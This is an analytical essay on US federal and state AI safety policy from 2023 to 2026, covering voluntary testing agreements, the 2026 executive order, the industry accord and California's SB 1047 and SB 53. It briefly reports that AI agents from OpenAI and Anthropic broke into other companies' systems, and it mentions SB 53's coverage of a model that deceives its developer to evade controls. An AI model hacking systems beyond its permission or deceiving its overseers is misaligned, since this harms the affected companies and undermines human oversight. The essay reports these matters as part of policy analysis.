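On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard unreleased model weights against theft. They also promised to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, to develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated content, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they promised to research AI's risks to society and to build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

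The White House set no penalty for breaking the voluntary commitments, and the companies could choose their own testers. The commitments that dealt with particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available, so they didn't apply to anything already on sale. Eight more companies signed in September 2023.

In November 2023, around the time of its summit at Bletchley Park, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute as a permanent body for testing AI models. Several leading developers agreed at the summit that governments should be able to test their models before and after release. But the institute is not a regulator, and no law requires developers to give it access to their models. The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that mostly writes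 technical standards.

The US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. The agreements set up a framework for giving the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to measure and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer, but neither company had to follow the suggestions.

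In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The Commerce Department told the center to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign AI systems too. Companies could still arrange voluntary tests through it. The testing agreements therefore continued after Biden, who started them, had left office and Trump had revoked his executive order on AI safety in January. The agreements cost little, companies accepted them, and they were easy to describe as security work, so the interest-based account would have predicted that they would last.

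Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on May 5, 2026 to give CAISI access to unreleased models for national security testing, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). This is a little narrower than the 2024 agreements, which also covered joint safety research, though the full terms of the new agreements may well include it.

### The order that Trump postponed

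Two weeks later the White House was ready to make testing more formal. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft executive order that mostly told federal agencies to strengthen their own computer networks. The disputed section directed agencies to design a voluntary review. A developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, give officials and selected "trusted partners" access up to 90 days before release to find and fix vulnerabilities.

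On May 19 the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on the plan for model review, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which cites The Information. The next day the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on the afternoon of May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington.

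Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, each spoke with the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to drop the signing. Its sources said they succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI development to move as fast as possible. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and he also mentioned the lead over China.

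Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, who may have wanted somebody else to get the blame or the credit. Axios didn't report what Musk and Zuckerberg said on their calls, and one of its sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico for a more mundane one, that the top chief executives couldn't attend the photo opportunity and were going to send more junior people. Still, Axios, Semafor, and Frazier and Rozenshtein all describe last-minute objections by Sacks, so these probably mattered.

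Twelve days later Trump signed the order in private.

| | Draft of May | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking part** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Government access before release** | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| **Mandatory licensing** | Disclaimed | Disclaimed |
| **Which models count** | Classified benchmark | Classified benchmark |
| **Clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities** | Led by the Treasury | Kept |

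By stopping the ceremony, the objectors may have won the shorter window, but not the licensing disclaimer, which was already in the draft. One assessment in BGR's analysis is that Sacks delayed the order but lost in the end, because Trump signed "practically the same document". The law firm Jones Walker points out that the change was to the provision that was most demanding for industry. Both descriptions seem right to me.

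It is hard to say how much the 60 days matter, because both limits are maximums in a program that companies can decline to join. The New York Times described the earlier version as allowing companies to share models 14 to 90 days ahead, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026), so even under the draft a developer might have offered only two weeks. But officials can easily come to expect the maximum. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that a lab that takes part releases its models later than one that doesn't, and they cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who counted six model releases in one recent three-month span. At that pace, a developer that waited 90 days could find its model outdated at launch.

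### Whose acceptance counted

OpenAI supported the draft, according to Semafor's source. Axios described technology companies as broadly supportive of testing, and five of them had already agreed to it. A forecaster who counted supportive companies on May 20 would have correctly predicted that Trump would sign the order but wrongly expected him to sign it the next day.

The order stalled even though most of the developers with something to lose either backed the draft or had not objected in public. Two chief executives and an investor with direct access to the president could delay the order, and perhaps narrow it, but they couldn't stop it. This case suggests that the number of companies in favor matters less to adoption than whether any opponent can reach the person who decides. That makes adoption harder to forecast, because private access to a president rarely shows up in consultation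 responses.

Musk's reported role is especially puzzling because xAI had signed its own testing agreement 16 days earlier. Perhaps he accepted a deal with a small technical center but not a standing process in which the National Security Agency set the threshold. Competition may also have been a reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with government testers since 2024 and a common review period would have disrupted them less than newcomers. This would fit Stigler's theory, but nobody has reported it as anyone's motive.

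Several groups wanted the order, or something stronger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted Trump to sign it. Days before the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures allied with Trump's movement urged the president to make testing mandatory. After the signing, Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Senator Josh Hawley and two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, all of whom wanted Congress to make reviews compulsory. The final order set up a voluntary review, shorter than the one in the draft. This was much closer to what the least willing companies wanted than to what the people asking for more wanted.

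This comparison is not a clean experiment, even though the two versions were so similar. No public evidence shows that the 30-day limit satisfied Musk, Zuckerberg or Sacks, and Trump may simply have listened to Bessent the second time. The security concern about models such as Mythos remained in June and probably explains why the order came back at all. Industry objections better explain the delay and the shorter window.

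The episode also offers some support for the ideas-based account. The Axios source who said that Trump hated regulation also dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". If that label helped to prevent the first signing, the order's association with one camp counted against it.

### A framework that the public can't read

The June order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and they designed it in talks with the companies. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, cites a Financial Times report from the start of July that the government was negotiating standards for new models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft and that the White House said on August 3 it had met the deadline.

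On August 4 officials went through the framework with staff from leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The companies attending agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. The order had classified the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework itself. Asked about this, an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone".

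The known details come from people in or near the meeting. Axios reported that a covered model has to be closed-source, state of the art and a national security risk, and that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two. (A closed-source model is one whose developer doesn't release its weights.) Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They asked companies to send models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the framework limits employees' access to it.

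That last condition is stricter than one would expect from a text written to please developers. A company normally uses its new model internally long before customers get it, and Nolan observes that earlier governance proposals often neglected internal use. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, as Nolan believes, a full 30-day review could slow the company's research as well as its sales.

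The exclusion of open models looks more like a concession. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes how the American companies had split before the meeting. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued through an open-weight coalition against early restrictions on models. Google proposed an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check voluntary safety audits. OpenAI wanted a single national standard in place of differing state rules, and Anthropic wanted mandatory tests. The framework gave the open-weight group most of what it wanted and was still voluntary for everyone else. According to Axios, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

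Security justifies only part of the exclusion of open models. Open models were not yet as capable as the best closed ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*), so testers with limited time might sensibly start with the closed ones. A voluntary American review also would not have reached Chinese developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that the review relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which Chinese developers don't care about. But neither reason explains why an American open model with dangerous capabilities should be exempt. Testing before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

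Smaller companies weren't part of the discussions. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports a worry that companies without a briefing may not volunteer because they don't know enough about the program. Nolan adds that some developers of open models fear the exemption, since customers might prefer closed models that look "government-approved". This is close to the entry barrier Stigler described, but it would work through reputation rather than a legal ban. It is unknown whether customers will behave this way.

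The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy makes the measure hard to score. The companies present accepted an agreed text, but outsiders can't check how many models have gone through the review or what happened when testers found a problem.

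### The accord of September 29

By the end of September, five weeks before the midterm elections, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development.

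Trump invited the industry's leaders to lunch at the White House on September 29 and signed a voluntary accord with them. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. The accord has four layers of checks, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out as follows:

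- controls inside the company on how it develops and runs its models
- internal monitoring of whether those controls work
- audits by an independent outside firm
- oversight by the company's board, through a committee that reads the auditors' reports

The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

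Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, and no government agency enforces it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He said he would name an official to oversee the agreement and was considering a board of about ten people to monitor AI safety. The text includes a statement that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but Trump promised the same day that he would never stifle AI's growth.

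NPR notes that some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House outside testing. The board committee is a more specific commitment than anything in the 2023 list. But the accord relies on auditors who work with the company, while the June order at least let government testers see the model.

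Musk and Zuckerberg both signed. If Semafor is right that they had fought the May draft, then they opposed a voluntary review by government agencies but accepted one by private auditors. That suggests that who does the review matters to some developers even when it is voluntary. But the two events were four months apart, and the hacking incidents in between had made it much harder for any AI company to refuse a request for more safety. Amodei, who wanted stronger measures, also signed, but he told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", so his signature isn't evidence that he thought the accord was enough.

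### How much influence, and how would anyone know?

The May phone calls are only one case. Researchers have tried to study industry influence more systematically, but each of their methods misses something.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems officials think about), 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These counts indicate which channels worried the experts, not how often those channels changed a decision. The interviews also date from a period when the federal government was more interested in safety rules than it was in 2025, so they are best treated as evidence about that earlier period.

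Birhane and colleagues (2026) instead searched news coverage and found 249 instances of influence, which they sorted into 27 mechanisms. Their collection is much larger and more recent. But journalists tend to cover attempts at influence that succeed and rarely hear about those that fail, so news reports can show that a mechanism exists but not how often it works.

The advocacy group Public Citizen has counted AI lobbying in 2025. Such counts come from federal disclosure filings, which name the client and the issue but don't have to state the client's position. Two companies lobbying on opposite sides of a bill both add to the total. An executive who only occasionally contacts officials doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so calls like those of May 20 and 21 would probably not appear. The counts can show that companies care about AI policy, but they are little help in determining who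 got what they wanted.

Donations have the same problem. Brockman and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times. Yet the order that OpenAI reportedly supported collapsed on the day of its signing, after calls from other people. The money may have helped bring it back, but there is no evidence for that either.

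### Did the companies accept, or give in?

A company may accept a mild measure because it expects a harsher one if it refuses. Its acceptance would then be partly a result of government pressure, and anyone relying on the interest-based account would credit industry with an outcome that officials had forced.

Companies were under pressure in 2026. Roll Call reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews before it settled on voluntary ones. Axios' *AI+ Government* described talks in May about several possible measures, including some form of licensing or approval for the limits that developers place on the government's use of their models. Such a measure would have worried any developer with those limits, although it differs from a license to release a model. By the August meeting, the companies had also seen Commerce force Anthropic to take two models offline. Jessica Ji, an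 analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the framework amounts to "soft compliance", because a company can't really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Companies' acceptance in August 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence of what they wanted than their support in May.

AI companies were under less pressure in 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order, Sacks was running a hands-off policy, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have let their testing agreements lapse without much fear of punishment. They kept the agreements, and by May 2026 Axios was describing voluntary testing by CAISI as normal for leading models. Fear of harsher rules therefore can't be the whole explanation, although quitting would also have been embarrassing and staying in was a very small burden.

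I find the other objection more serious. Officials negotiated the 2026 framework with the companies that would use it. If a government keeps revising a text until the companies stop objecting, nearly every voluntary measure will have industry acceptance by the time it is adopted, and the correlation will be almost no evidence about causes. The best remedy is to score companies' reactions to the earliest known version of a measure. For the 2026 order, that is the May draft, which OpenAI supported and, if Semafor is right, Musk and Zuckerberg opposed. This mixed score is a weak predictor of whether Trump would sign, but a better predictor of what he signed, which was a voluntary order with a shorter review.

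Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote in May that voluntary measures had become the upper limit of the administration's frontier AI policy rather than its minimum. The framework and the accord stayed within that limit. Commerce's order to Anthropic went beyond it, and was the only measure that summer for which the government hadn't asked the company to agree.

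## Cost: who pays for a rule, and how much

Voluntary testing is cheap for AI developers, which is partly why companies could accept it. Other measures would have cost them much more, and some imposed costs on people outside the companies.

A developer can plan for paperwork and audits because it knows roughly how many lawyers and engineers the work will take. Legal liability is harder to budget for, because a company might pay nothing for ten years and then lose a lawsuit over a disaster. Delaying a release loses sales, and perhaps customers who switch to a rival for good. Some safeguards also make the product worse. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, flagged a larger number of harmless coding requests. Taxpayers fund the officials who test models and read companies' reports, and people who live near a data center may pay through their utility bills.

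How a cost is distributed can matter more than its total. California's Justice Department expected to need about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, according to the California Senate Rules Committee (2025). That is about five cents a year for each of the state's roughly 39 million residents, too little to prompt most people to call a legislator. If one small start-up had to pay the same $2 million, its founders would probably lobby against the law immediately. A company with billions in revenue could pay it easily, and might prefer to if it expected a harsher law otherwise.

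### SB 1047 and SB 53, clause by clause

Senator Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. He introduced SB 53 early in 2025, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on September 29. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

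The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as both houses passed it, with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular purpose.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who it covers** | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train; those who spent over $10 million fine-tuning one; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
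| **Release** | Banned if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to stop training, the model and every copy it controls | No duty |
| **Liability** | Duty of reasonable care; the attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm |
| **Audits** | Outside audit every year from 2026 | Optional, but the developer must disclose any outside evaluators' role |
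| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| **Largest penalty** | 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation, whether or not it caused harm |

The release ban and the duty of reasonable care were probably the most expensive parts of SB 1047, because a developer would have had to guess what a court would later call unreasonable. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, so the developer can reduce its costs by promising less. Anthropic (2024) had warned of this weakness in a letter to Newsom about SB 1047, which said that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic still endorsed SB 53 a year later.

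The shutdown duty in SB 1047's final text covered only copies of a model under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to switch off models that other people had already downloaded. Opponents called the duty a "kill switch", which made it sound broader than it was. Even so, experts told CSIS that staunch European supporters of AI safety would have considered SB 1047 too burdensome, and negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power.

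SB 53 gives developers more time to report incidents than SB 1047 would have, and requires them to report fewer. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after somebody has died or been hurt, although it also covers a model that, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

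SB 53 became cheaper for companies as it moved through the legislature. Legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and later removed it, according to CSIS. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and allowed developers to withhold their risk assessments of internally used models from the public, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

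### Where each company stood

Anthropic first wrote that it did not support SB 1047 "in its current form" and asked for amendments. Legislators adopted many of them, and on August 21, 2024, the company told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now likely outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. It said companies like itself could feasibly comply. Its remaining concerns included the rules for auditors and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm had occurred.

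OpenAI's letter to Wiener, which asked for federal rules instead, has the same date. In it, OpenAI (2024) warned that engineers and companies might leave California but did not estimate the cost of compliance. Wiener answered that the company had not criticized "a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google told legislators the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The Markup also counts Microsoft, which sent legislators a long letter, among the opponents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Elon Musk was an exception among the heads of large developers, posting that California should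 probably pass it.

Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It had more reason to worry than Anthropic because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care over what other people might do with modified copies of their models, which is much harder for a company that can't see or recall those copies. The same clause could therefore cost one company much more than another.

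More than 130 start-up founders also signed a letter against SB 1047, although the $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them. They depended on open models from larger companies and feared losing them. Ion Stoica, a cofounder of the software company Databricks, predicted to The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. By 2026 Chinese models dominated open-model usage on OpenRouter, even though Newsom had vetoed the bill.

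SB 53 met less resistance from developers. Anthropic was the first large AI company to support it, and did so before Newsom signed it, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. After the signing, Meta called it "a positive step", as KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports, and OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all warned about the burden of state AI laws in general, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

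Trade groups were much more hostile to SB 53 than frontier developers were. The Senate Rules Committee's September 9, 2025 list of opponents includes eight business groups and no frontier developers. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, notes that some of the groups asking for a veto had Meta or OpenAI as members. A company can stay polite in public while its trade association opposes a bill, so a record of company statements probably understates opposition to SB 53.

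### The governor's reasons

Newsom (2024) did not mention compliance costs in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

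SB 53 has the same features that Newsom criticized in SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, applies regardless of whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, and has a revenue test that focuses the heaviest duties even more narrowly on big companies. Newsom's objection to the threshold therefore can't explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other, but SB 53's lighter duties can. However, a crude threshold does less damage when crossing it leads only to disclosure, and by 2025 Newsom also had the expert report he had commissioned after the veto.

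Both bills had strong support in the California legislature. The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and SB 53 by 37 to 0 a year later. A model that counted legislators' support would not have predicted the bills' different outcomes, which depended on whether the governor used his veto.

Governor Newsom had an economic reason to care about the companies' costs. His veto message began by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) repeats the figure. If those companies left, the state would lose jobs and tax revenue, so costs imposed on them could also fall on the public. But companies can easily threaten to leave without doing so. Wiener recalled that people in the technology industry had predicted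 an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and that it never happened.

### A worked example

The Senate Rules Committee estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost developers, so the comparison below uses the state's figure as a rough stand-in. The Justice Department would spend $2 million a year on eight lawyers, analysts and other staff, plus consultants. The comparison assumes that a developer's compliance team costs the same, and that releasing a model a week late loses the developer a fifth of that week's revenue. Both companies are invented, and the smaller one is right at the revenue threshold in SB 53 and the cost threshold in SB 1047.

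| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Annual revenue (assumed)** | $500 million | $10 billion |
| **Cost of training its model (assumed)** | $100 million | $1 billion |
| **Compliance team, per year (assumed)** | $2 million | $2 million |
| **The team as a share of training cost** | 2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| **One week's delay (assumed loss)** | $1.9 million | $38 million |
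| **Largest SB 53 fine, one violation** | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Largest SB 1047 fine, first violation** | $10 million | $100 million |

The paperwork is a small expense for both companies, and a smaller share of the larger one's training cost. If the paperwork actually cost five times as much, it would still be 10 percent of the smaller developer's training cost and 1 percent of the larger one's. It could also cost less, because SB 53's sponsors argued that the law requires little beyond what large developers already do voluntarily.

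For the larger developer, a one-week delay costs about 19 times as much as a year of paperwork. This helps explain why companies cared so much about the length of the federal review in 2026. SB 53 has no waiting period, so a developer can publish the required report on the day it releases the model.

Liability looks cheap on average but could be very expensive in the worst case. SB 1047 counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm if it did at least $500 million of damage. If a developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of having to pay $500 million for such an attack, its expected cost would be $500,000 a year, a quarter of the compliance budget. It would pay nothing in most years, but in a very bad year it would owe $500 million, which is the smaller company's entire revenue.

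### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out closer to SB 1047. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred some releases, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An early version also required outside evaluations, which CSIS says faced fierce opposition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, it no longer included outside evaluations or whistleblower protections, and it used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

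The Carnegie Endowment describes New York's rules as harmonizing directly with California's. A developer that has already written a safety framework for California can use most of it in New York. When a second state closely copies the first state's rule, companies therefore spend much less to comply with it than they spent on the first.

Illinois copied other states' laws less closely. Its SB 315, which became law in mid-2026, builds on the California and New York laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). It has no shutdown duty, and its reporting deadlines match California's, but it requires the outside evaluations that both other states had dropped. This weakens the argument that mandatory audits were simply too expensive to pass. One possible explanation is that by 2026 the largest developers were already preparing most of the documents an evaluator would need, so the audit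 added less to their costs than it would have in 2024.

### What the public would not pay for

A government can adopt a measure cheaply but give it too little money to achieve much. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in the summer of 2026. That was about 18 percent of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated it needed to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan, as Axios reported. Even $84 million would have been less than the minimum training cost for a single model to be covered by SB 1047.

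The estimate comes from an organization that wants the government to do more of this work, so CAISI might manage with less. The shortage is still plausible, because Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. Anthropic has promised computing power for government tests, which helps the budget but makes the tester depend on the company whose model it is testing.

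California has a smaller version of the same problem. The state Justice Department warned that it would need extra money to carry out its part of SB 53. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million, but that part has no effect until the legislature funds it.

No company has to lobby against a testing center for it to stay small, because few voters have heard of CAISI.

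### Data centers

Residents notice data centers, and many vote against them. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

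These votes are hard to explain with a simple interest-based account. The companies opposed the limits and stood to lose projects. Security arguments favored building, since the administration treats leadership in AI as a national-security goal. Two of the three factors therefore suggested that the limits would fail.

Cost explains the result only if it includes the harm residents would face without the limits. Strictly, higher bills and dirtier air are costs of the data center, while the limit itself burdens the company and may reduce the town's tax revenue. Anyone who counts the votes as support for the interest-based account has to compare the costs of acting with the costs of doing nothing, and do the same for every other measure. The disasters SB 1047 might have prevented would then count in its favor, and nobody knows how to price them.

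The difference may lie in who could see the burden and who made the decision. Residents can see the burden on their utility bills, and in these towns they voted on the matter themselves. SB 1047's supporters had to persuade one governor to impose a definite cost on some of his state's most valuable companies to reduce a risk that might never materialize. A town could reject a building without any agreement among rival camps of AI experts, so the ballot results also give little support to the ideas-based account.

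### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have saved the AI industry money, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all pushed for federal legislation to block state AI laws.

The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The industry was also divided, since Dario Amodei had argued publicly against it. Still, the companies that wanted the moratorium could not get it, even though it imposed no requirements on them. The burden would have fallen on states, which had already passed laws on matters such as deepfakes and would have had trouble enforcing them. Attorneys general from both parties objected.

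A second attempt in Congress had also failed by April 2026 (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*). In December 2025, Trump gave the companies part of what they wanted by executive order. According to CSIS, the order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. Trump could issue the order without 51 Senate votes, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

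### Is cost a separate factor?

When a rule burdens companies, much of the effect of its cost seems to come from making companies more or less willing to accept it. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, legislators removed the release ban, the shutdown duty, the audits and most of the financial risk, and the large developers softened their opposition. Giving SB 53 one point for low cost and another for industry acceptance would partly count the same fact twice.

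Cost is only one reason companies resist a rule, so their opposition doesn't always rise and fall with it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same duties under SB 1047 but took opposite positions in letters written on the same day. OpenAI mainly objected to a state making the rules, and a cheaper state bill would not have resolved that. Andreessen Horowitz criticized even the much lighter SB 53 for regulating how companies develop AI, which is an objection of principle, or perhaps a worry about what the next law would add. Trade groups also fought SB 53, although its sponsors described it as close to existing practice.

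Cost is more useful as a separate factor when someone other than the developer pays. Concern about residents' utility bills helped defeat data centers that the industry wanted, and states refused to accept a moratorium that would have burdened them but cost companies nothing. Taxpayers fund CAISI, and a forecaster could not have learned from the developers' testing agreements how little money it would have for the work.

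## Licensing, compute caps and pauses: proposals that did not become law

Between 2023 and early December 2026, Congress passed no law that required a license for frontier models, capped training compute or ordered a pause. According to the interest-based account, these measures failed because they served no existing security goal and developers didn't want them. This explanation fits caps and pauses fairly well. It is less convincing for licensing, which OpenAI and Microsoft supported in 2023. It is weakest for the autumn of 2026, when the heads of several leading developers asked for limits on their own industry and Congress didn't pass any.

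### How each measure would work

Under a licensing law, a developer would apply to a government agency before training or releasing a model above some threshold. The agency would review the developer's test results, security and plans for accidents. It could grant the license, attach conditions or refuse, and it could revoke the license later. The developer would give up control over its release date and, if licensing came after training, could be refused after spending a billion dollars on the model. Licensing before training would avoid that waste, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

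A compute cap leaves officials less to judge. A developer can estimate training compute before it starts, using a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A regulator that knows where the chips are and can inspect data centers could check whether a developer had stayed under a compute cap. The developer would have to give up larger models, even safe ones. A fixed cap also gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

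A pause stops some kinds of AI training for a set time or until developers meet a condition. Companies could agree to one, or a government could order it. Either way, a developer that pauses loses part of its lead if a rival at home or abroad keeps training.

### The proposals of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

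In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause was a poor idea in 2023. He says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

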